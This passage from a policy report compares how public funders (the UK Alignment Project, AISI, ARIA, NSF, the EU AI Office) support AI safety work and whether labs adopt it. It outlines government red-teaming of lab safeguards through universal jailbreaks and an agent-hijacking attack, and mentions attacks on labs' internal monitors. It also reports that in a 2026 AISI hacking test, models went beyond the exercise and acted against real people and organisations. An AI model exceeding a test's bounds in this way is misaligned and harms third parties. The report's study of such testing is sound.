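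The 8% may be too low for this fund. AISI pays grant holders monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, whereas ELSA sent the Commission two progress reports in three years. AISI makes advance payments only in exceptional cases, so a small non-profit usually also has to find the first month's salaries elsewhere.

### Computing and mentoring

Grant holders can also get computing power and advice. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that Amazon's cloud business offered credits worth up to £5 million at the launch. At €2 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or 48,000 for each of the 60 projects. With its share, a team could train a billion-weight language model more than 25 times. But the total is less than a tenth of the GPU-hours Meta used for one large model in 2024, so the credits help more with experiments on small models than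 with the problem of scale.

The advice may help grant winners more than the credits do. AISI's alignment researchers help shape a project before the final decision and can stay in touch while it runs. Many of the winners come from fields such as economics and mathematics and may never have worked on AI safety. A mentor who knows AI safety can tell them early if a lab has already tried their idea.

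Three of the projects show how far the fund ranges:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes explanations and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, whose results should be easier to predict.

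The optimiser would be the hardest of the three for a frontier lab to adopt, because the lab would have to change the core of its training and repeat the experiments at full scale. The economists' work might influence how a lab designs its products without anyone outside the lab noticing.

### Whether company money steers the topics

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, governments and charities also contribute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A company that pays for research on the dangers of its own products might prefer some topics to others.

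In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI denies having any influence on the selection and describes its money as a way to fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February, after the topics were fixed and experts had assessed the proposals. At the average grant size, its money pays for about 12 extra projects.

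The argument from dates doesn't apply to Anthropic and Amazon, which backed the fund from the start. It also doesn't apply to later rounds, when AISI's officials will know which companies might pay again. The officials could avoid topics that might annoy those companies without being told to.

People may matter more than money here. The fund's expert advisers include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero won a grant. AISI didn't say in its announcement whether he stepped aside from that decision. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, and good alignment advisers with no ties to labs or applicants would be hard to find. But a public fund should explain how it handles such ties.

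OpenAI says it gave money to the Alignment Project so that outsiders could pursue ideas that may not fit any lab's plans, including research that would matter if today's methods stopped working. Such work has high additionality, because the labs would not have done it, but it is also the work they are least likely to use soon. Anyone who judges the project by adoption in 2027 will probably be disappointed, even if the funders chose well.

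### First results and the missing second round

At least one paper from the fund was out by September 2026, seven months after the awards. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) is about a method of training a model on texts about good behaviour, between its general training and the training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers thank both the Alignment Project and the donor Coefficient Giving, so only part of the credit belongs to the fund. Judging by the projects' dates alone, an assessment consortium's first paper would probably take longer, coming 14 to 20 months after the bid.

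The paper cites work on the same method by OpenAI, published in March 2026, and by Anthropic, published in May. So far the labs have influenced the grant holders, not the other way round. But the choice of subject should make adoption more likely, because both labs have people who already work on it and could judge a new result within days. A paper on an unfamiliar subject might go unread.

AISI also supports research by providing only computing power. Geodesic Research, a donor-funded group, used Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). The researchers write that the work "was made possible only by" this access. Researchers have reason to be generous when they thank a sponsor, but this is an unusually direct statement that the work depended on public support. The public paid neither the salaries nor the cost of a large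 grant competition.

The fund's future is less clear. In February 2026 AISI and the government both promised that a second round would open that summer. AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. It also wrote that the whole £27 million had been awarded in the first round, which may explain the change.

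Researchers who had saved a proposal for the summer had nowhere to submit it. Horizon is slow, but the Commission publishes its topics up to two years ahead and usually keeps to them. A university deciding whether to hire a safety researcher for four years may value that predictability more than a quick funding decision.

AISI has also run smaller competitions. It opened the first, on risks to infrastructure and society, in October 2024, received more than 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and funded 20 with up to £200,000 each. Its Challenge Fund, from March 2025, has the same upper limit. AISI's *Grants* gives target times that total eight to ten weeks from outline to decision. Applicants have to propose research that would not happen without the money, though officials can rarely check whether this is true.

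### Inspect, a public tool for testing models

AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, some of whom used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They don't have to win a grant before they start a project. At the Commission's rate for research staff, 100 people would cost €6.6 million a year, at least twice ELSA's annual funding. AISI must pay much more than the Commission's rate to attract people from the labs.

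AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing AI models, which it released in spring 2024. A researcher gives Inspect a set of tasks and specifies which tools the model may use and how to score its answers. Inspect runs the model on every task, if necessary inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model's code can do no harm. It records each step so another researcher can repeat the test on a different model or look for where an attempt went wrong. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

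By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code, according to AISI. After a three-month trial, Apollo Research replaced its own testing software with Inspect and now builds all its new tests in it. METR has based its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. Apollo and METR both test frontier models for the labs, so some of the results in the labs' system cards probably come from tests that use Inspect. This counts as indirect adoption at level two (testing).

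Inspect also has a permanent owner, which a consortium's software often lacks. AISI has kept developing it for more than two years, and in June 2026 added a guide to the systems around it, such as those for running untrusted code safely and tracking spending. One developer, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Many organisations now work on it, and they joined once they could see that it was useful, without needing a grant agreement.

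### How government tests changed the labs' safeguards

AISI's tests have affected the labs more directly than any of the consortium work above. In May 2025 its researchers began attacking the safeguards OpenAI was preparing against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out that July and August. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question on a subject.

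OpenAI gave AISI's testers far more access than the public has, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of the usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the systems that watch for misuse. OpenAI could also switch off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and AISI attacked it again.

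The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed faults in its software and in how it enforced its rules. It also retrained some classifiers and used the jailbreaks AISI had found to measure and improve its monitoring. This is level three, building in, because results from a public body went into the safeguards of a released product. It would be level four if bad results would have delayed a release, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they would have.

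Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case involving the classifiers that protect Claude. Government testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic fixed several individually, but one attack led it to restructure its safeguards to stop a whole class of attacks.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first its staff thought nobody could exploit them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, a method closely related to indirect prompt injection, and took control in about half their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

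AISI could go further than the Saarbrücken group because the labs let it see their defences and it could test each correction within a week. A consortium with the same access could in principle do the same, but labs would find a consortium harder to vet. AISI's staff also bring security expertise from government that few universities have.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts themselves, and both benefit from appearing open to scrutiny. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the labs made concrete improvements, but cites the companies' own posts. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Nobody has published the share of attacks that worked before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

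Some of the flaws would have been found without AISI, since OpenAI's testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns and involved several other outside groups. But AISI found weaknesses in a specific version at a specific time, and OpenAI can identify the corrections that followed. No paper in this field has as clear a record of leading to specific changes.

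AISI tested 16 models in its first year. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that the total had passed 30 by December 2025. In 2026 it also began attacking the monitors that labs use internally. Many of its findings lead to no change that outsiders can identify, and system cards often just report them.

A public institute that tests dangerous abilities can also cause harm. On 25 July 2026 AISI started a routine test of hacking skills in which models from two labs went beyond the exercise. It told OpenAI on 3 August. In one case Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack through a software project that other programs rely on. AISI later disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security and studied why the model attempted the attack. A university consortium that ran the same tests would face the same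 danger, probably with fewer security staff.

AISI also depends on the labs' goodwill. Its agreements with them are voluntary, and a lab that disliked its findings could give it less access next time. The outside assessors who now work inside OpenAI depend on that lab's goodwill in the same way.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

In a third approach to public funding, a research agency chooses a goal, funds several teams under separate contracts, and appoints a director who can reallocate the money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has given £59 million to one such programme, Safeguarded AI, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

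The original aim, from early 2024, was to get useful work from powerful AI under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act, for instance on a power grid, only if a proof showed the action was safe enough. ARIA hoped that success in a few industries would persuade the world that nobody should deploy powerful AI without such a gatekeeper.

About 30% of the budget, £18 million, was for machine learning. ARIA (2025) planned to give all of it to a single non-profit, which would train AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on their proposals. This is unusual because the funder bears the application costs instead of the universities.

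ARIA cancelled the competition in 2025, shortly before the final applications were due. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought the labs' ordinary models would soon be able to do most of what the £18 million was meant to achieve. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call.

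Critics of Horizon worry that models will overtake a project before it starts, and that happened here. ARIA could respond in a few conversations because it had not signed the contract and one director was in charge. If a consortium had already won the money for a fixed work plan, its partners might have spent two years building something the labs were about to release.

The same freedom meant that the five teams lost a chance they had prepared for, though ARIA had paid for their time. It also makes the programme vulnerable to one person's errors of judgement. Dalrymple has already made one forecast that was too cautious, and his second could turn out to be too bold.

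ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a narrower purpose. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack. It starts with cybersecurity and formal verification. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not only the inputs that someone thought to test.

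ARIA now takes proposals for this work at any time and reviews them every quarter. Teams build a secure piece of software in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The cancelled grant would also have required little paperwork, which ARIA called "light touch quarterly reporting".

Dalrymple hopes that frontier labs will use the toolkit, which will be open source, to train their models. Labs need hard tasks with reliable scoring, and a proof checker is much harder for a model to fool than a set of test cases. If a lab trained a model this way, the work would reach level three. But the lab would mainly gain a model that is better at proofs and programming, which could make software safer but wouldn't by itself make the model behave well. Ammann doesn't name a lab that uses the tools, and she expects the most important applications to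 come after the programme ends.

### The US programme on safe learning systems

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited bids for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that use machine learning, with $20 million to spend over two years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $5 million of this. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered projects up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four.

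The NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each. The first bids were due on 26 May 2023, and the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics group, reported on the awards that same year. The wait for awards was therefore at most 219 days, at least 25 days less than the Horizon average.

Six of the 11 grants involved two or three universities, so not all of them went to single teams. The projects are still far smaller than most Horizon consortia, though the six joint ones will also have needed some coordination.

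Most of the projects have little to do with frontier models. Researchers on NSF's published list planned to monitor robots, protect power systems and find rare situations in which a self-driving car would crash. Only two of the 11 projects clearly concern generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois. ELSA's publications had a similar balance, which suggests that the mix of topics comes from what university researchers work on and what funders request, rather than from the consortium form.

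The call also excluded research on protecting AI systems from adversaries, which ruled out work on jailbreaks and prompt injection three months after the release of ChatGPT. Labs' most visible use of outside research since then has been on these subjects. The exclusion was a reasonable division of labour, since the NSF had other programmes for security, but it made this programme less likely to produce anything a frontier lab would need.

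The NSF did better than most funders on two points. It barred employees of its philanthropic partners from taking part in any proposal, which is stricter than anything the Alignment Project has announced. It also defined success by whether developers could afterwards explain why their systems are safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. A funder could test that by asking developers. If the NSF has done so, it has not made the results prominent.

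AI Forge, a newer American plan run jointly by the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, would move faster. It would give universities about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, according to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software. The results would have to be open source.

### The forms compared

| Form | Money | Wait after the deadline | Overhead | Main output | Highest level of adoption found |
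|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon consortium grant | €3.5 million per grant on the assessment call | 244 days on average | About 20%, or 32% on the assessment call | Papers, benchmarks, policy advice | 1, with looser influence on defences against prompt injection and on RLHF |
| Alignment Project | About £450,000 per project | At most 162 days to the announcement | 14% to 23% | First papers | None yet |
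| AISI's own research | More than 100 technical staff | None | Unknown | Inspect, attacks on safeguards, model tests | 3 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Unknown | Unknown | Open-source toolkit, still unfinished | None yet |
| NSF's safe learning programme | About $1 million per project | At most 219 days | Unknown | University research, mostly on robots and vehicles | Unknown |

The overhead figures for the first two forms depend partly on assumptions about how long people spend on bids. Figures for the NSF and ARIA are missing for lack of evidence. Both agencies know how many bids they received, and anyone could use that number to make the same estimate. AISI's own research needs no bids, but the comparison should include the cost of the institute's managers, security staff and procurement rules.

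The two entries are "none yet" because Alignment Project teams had been at work for less than a year by December 2026 and ARIA's toolkit isn't finished. They are almost no evidence of whether labs will use the results. The NSF's first projects have had three years, which is long enough for labs to have used some of the results, but nobody seems to have checked.

AISI's level three is the best-documented entry and also the one most likely to mislead, because labs choose which outside help they disclose. Unlike the others, AISI finds faults in safeguards that a lab is about to release, which the lab can act on at once. Most of the grants pay for new methods, which take longer and more often fail. The table therefore supports having a standing institute test unreleased models, but it can't show that an institute would be better than a consortium at inventing a training method.

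AISI is well placed to fill part of the gap because it turned down 41 shortlisted teams in the Alignment Project, compared with only five near misses on the Commission's assessment call. In 2028 it could ask all 101 shortlisted teams what they had published and who had used it. If labs had adopted the work of six funded teams and two unfunded ones, chance could easily explain the difference. But counts of papers, software and people trained would be large enough to show whether the funding had made a substantial difference.

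## Contracts and legal duties as a route into the labs

None of the funders described so far can make a lab use anything. Even AISI's tests depend on agreements that a lab could end. A public body with legal powers can also commission safety work as its first customer, or place duties on companies that they can't meet without such work. The EU is trying both through the AI Office.

### The AI Office's tender

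In April 2025 the Commission announced that the AI Office would seek contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. The call opened in July, and bids were due on 25 August (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at €9.08 million. techUK, a British trade association, reported that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, not Horizon.

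The tender has six parts, called lots, and organisations could bid for each one separately. Five lots cover a type of risk each, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the official notice, lists similar tasks for all five risks. Contractors must:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what threshold officials should act
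- build new tests that are "private to the Commission"
- fit existing public tests into the same framework
- write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments
- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task
- brief officials regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards

The winners have announced their contracts separately. FAR.AI announced on 3 February that it would lead the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Technopolis Group announced its work on "sociotechnical" risks, such as discrimination, on 6 February (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026). Its announcement gives no lot number, but the subject matches lot 5. Capgemini (2026), a French consulting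 and technology company, announced on 5 November that it would lead the work on cyber risks.

Capgemini's consortium appeared nine months after FAR.AI's but comes under the same 2025 tender. A footnote in Capgemini's announcement cites lot 2, with the same reference number that FAR.AI gives for lot 1.

The budgets in the table come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an employee of a company that helps organisations bid for public contracts.

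| Lot | Budget | Leader | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini | Wavestone and LNE |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | None found | None found |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | None found | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
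| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | None found | None found |

Technopolis Group held its first project meeting in January 2026, between 129 and 159 days after the bid deadline. By comparison, a Horizon consortium waits 244 days on average just to sign its grant agreement. The cyber lot seems to have taken much longer, since Capgemini's announcement came 437 days after the deadline, but Capgemini doesn't say when it signed and may have started work earlier.

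### How a contract differs from a grant

With a Horizon grant, the Commission describes the outcomes it wants and researchers propose how to reach them, whereas with a contract the Commission lists the tasks itself and pays a supplier to complete them.

| | Horizon grant | AI Office contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task? | The Commission sets the outcomes, and the partners plan the research | The AI Office, which can also order evaluations as it needs them |
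| Who owns the results? | The partners | Normally the EU, though contractors keep what they made earlier |
| Who can use them? | Anyone, if the partners publish them | The AI Office, and others if it agrees |
| Who must use them? | Nobody | Nobody, but the AI Office has ordered them for its own enforcement work |

A contract therefore solves one of ELSA's problems, which was that nobody was waiting for most of its results. But the customer is a regulator, the AI Office. Even after the AI Office receives a test and runs it, adoption begins only when a lab acts on the score.

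A government can also buy tests without a consortium. AISI (2025) gave an outside organisation a £2.3 million contract to run a fund that buys evaluations of dangerous abilities.

### Two very different consortia

FAR.AI is an AI safety non-profit based in California. Its main partners are SecureBio, which made the virology test VCT, and SaferAI, which specialises in modelling risks. GovAI, a research institute, is a subcontractor that will help describe threats. Nemesys Insights brings expertise in the weapons, and Equistamp will help build the evaluations. The Horizon call on AI assessment excluded American organisations, so FAR.AI and SecureBio could not have taken part from the United States.

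SecureBio (2026) says that over three years it will add VCT to the Commission's framework, write tests for biological threats that current tests miss, and measure how well human experts do on them. OpenAI and Anthropic were using VCT before this contract existed, so the contract didn't lead them to adopt it, but the Commission's money could make a difference through the new tests. The FAR.AI newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* adds that the consortium will check whether proposed safeguards reduce the risks, which is closer to AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards.

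Capgemini is a consulting firm with more than 410,000 employees and revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025. Wavestone is also a consulting firm, and LNE is France's public laboratory for measurement and testing. They will model new kinds of cyberattack, build tests, design technical methods for checking compliance and assess models on request. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the consortium aims to standardise tests of offensive hacking skills.

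SamuelK complained in 2025 that AI contracts kept going to "the same standard consultants" because those firms understood the paperwork. SamuelK's employer makes its money from bids, so it has an interest in this complaint. Still, consultancies lead two of the three lots with a known winner. Both brought in specialists, such as LNE and the Dutch research organisation TNO, and it's too early to tell who will do the technical work. But the CBRN lot shows that a small group of AI safety organisations can win.

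### From the AI Act to a lab's test suite

The contracts get their force from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The chain from the law to a particular model has five steps:

1. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times as many in 2024, so today's frontier models are well above the line.
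2. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to try attacking it. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
3. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and report to the AI Office. They must normally bring in independent outside evaluators too.
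4. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigation. It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
5. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

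Labs can use outside research at the second and third steps, because they have to keep up with the state of the art. If a consortium published a clearly better test for biological risks, a lab that kept using an older one might have to explain why. But neither the Act nor the Code prescribes particular tests. The lab first decides what counts as state of the art, and the AI Office can disagree later.

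At the fourth step, the Commission needs tests of its own, which the tender is meant to provide. The first four lots cover the four risks that the Code requires signatories to examine in every case: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Technopolis Group's work on sociotechnical risks is less closely tied to what labs must do, because those risks are not on that list.

Some research affects labs by shaping the rules, without labs having to choose to use it. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's research centre coordinated outside experts working on how to classify models and when they might pose systemic risks. Their work informed official guidelines on the scope of labs' legal duties, according to the European Commission (2025).

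The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does something similar for how companies organise themselves. It interprets a commitment to name who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who checks that the system works. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist. The same commitment requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. That could ease one obstacle to adoption, since a safety team that wants to try an outside method usually has to compete for these resources.

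### Who signed, and when enforcement began

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they must show compliance in some other way.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties or demand access to models until 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

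A formal request from the Commission is a firmer basis for access than the voluntary arrangements that let assessors into Anthropic and OpenAI, because refusing it can lead to a fine. Under a voluntary arrangement, a lab can narrow a pilot project, as Apollo Research found.

### Whether the law will secure adoption

A legal duty changes a lab's calculation by making it costly to do nothing. Leaving reputation aside, the threat of a fine is worth roughly

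*expected fine = chance of a fine × size of the fine*

A hypothetical lab with annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If it thinks that skipping a safeguard carries a 5% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is €30 million. The lab would save money by adopting a safeguard that costs €10 million but not one that costs €100 million. An order to restrict the model in Europe could cost far more than the fine, so the real incentive may be stronger.

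The chance of a fine depends on whether the AI Office can detect a problem and prove it. Better tests could help it do both, which is the best argument for the tender. If they raised the chance in the example from 5% to 10%, the expected fine would double to €60 million. The same tests could raise the expected fine for every lab, even if no lab used them.

The first difficulty is that a lab can pass a test without changing how it builds models. It could use a filter to block the subjects the test covers and leave the training unchanged. Even when the Commission finds a risk, the company will usually choose the remedy. The law therefore creates much more demand for tests than for new training methods, but most of ELSA's technical research was on methods.

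Evaluators can make this kind of narrow compliance harder by attacking a model in ways the lab hasn't prepared for. The notice allows such work, and FAR.AI plans to do it. OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers after AISI's attacks, though AISI could not compel it to. If a lab passes a demanding test without changing its model, the model may already be safe, leaving the lab nothing to adopt.

The second difficulty is secrecy. Private tests stay out of training data, but a lab can't use them during development and other researchers can't check them for errors. Testing can also expose the questions, because a lab may be able to record what officials send to a model on its own computers. The AI Office would need an agreement about logs or a supply of fresh questions.

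The AI Office could publish the risk models, thresholds and reporting templates while keeping its current test questions secret, and release old questions as it replaces them. A lab could then build its own version of a test and use it months before releasing a model. This would spread the method, but the Commission would have to decide to publish the material.

The budgets are a more serious limitation. If the CBRN contract is worth the full €1.8 million, six organisations share €600,000 a year, enough for nine researchers at the Commission's rate. Specialists in California cost much more. Over three years, all six lots would pay for about 46 people at that rate, less than half of AISI's technical staff. The AI Office needs fewer people than a lab because it checks evaluations that the lab has paid for, but uplift studies need many participants and could quickly use up the budget of a single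 lot.

Woollacott suggests that the Capgemini work could lead to mandatory technical audits before the most capable models reach the EU market, but a contract can't create that duty. The Act lets the Commission evaluate models without making its approval a condition of release, so a general system of pre-release audits by the regulator would need new legislation.

### The evidence so far

The Commission has had its powers for four months, and there is no public sign yet that a lab has changed a model because of a test from the tender. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first test of the new rules. Labs will learn more about the chance of a fine from how the Commission handles these incidents than from any contract.

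It's also hard to say how much the Code has changed the labs that signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for testing models for dangerous abilities in 2023, two years before the Code, and would probably have kept testing without it. The Code makes it harder for them to stop, for instance if a competitor releases models faster by testing less. It probably has a larger effect on companies that tested little before.

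The requirement for outside evaluators may have a larger effect, because it creates paying customers for a service that donors have mostly funded until now. The European Commission invited experts to apply by 21 June 2026 for a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. The results are in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict standards could exclude university groups with little experience of frontier models, while loose ones would let labs hire the evaluators least likely to cause them trouble. The tender already raises a question about independence, since SecureBio will help the regulator assess companies that use SecureBio's tests.

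The AI Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask for expert advice on embedded evaluations like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could come to expect these evaluations, which are currently voluntary.

The contracts could also give Horizon projects a way into the labs. The two projects on AI assessment will probably have first results by mid-2027. The AI Office's contractors must add public tests to its framework, and at least one of the contracts runs until the end of 2028. A good test from a Horizon consortium could therefore reach the AI Office within months of publication, and the Commission could run it on a frontier model even if the lab didn't know about the project. For this to work, the consortium's partners would have to write software that a contractor can run without their help.
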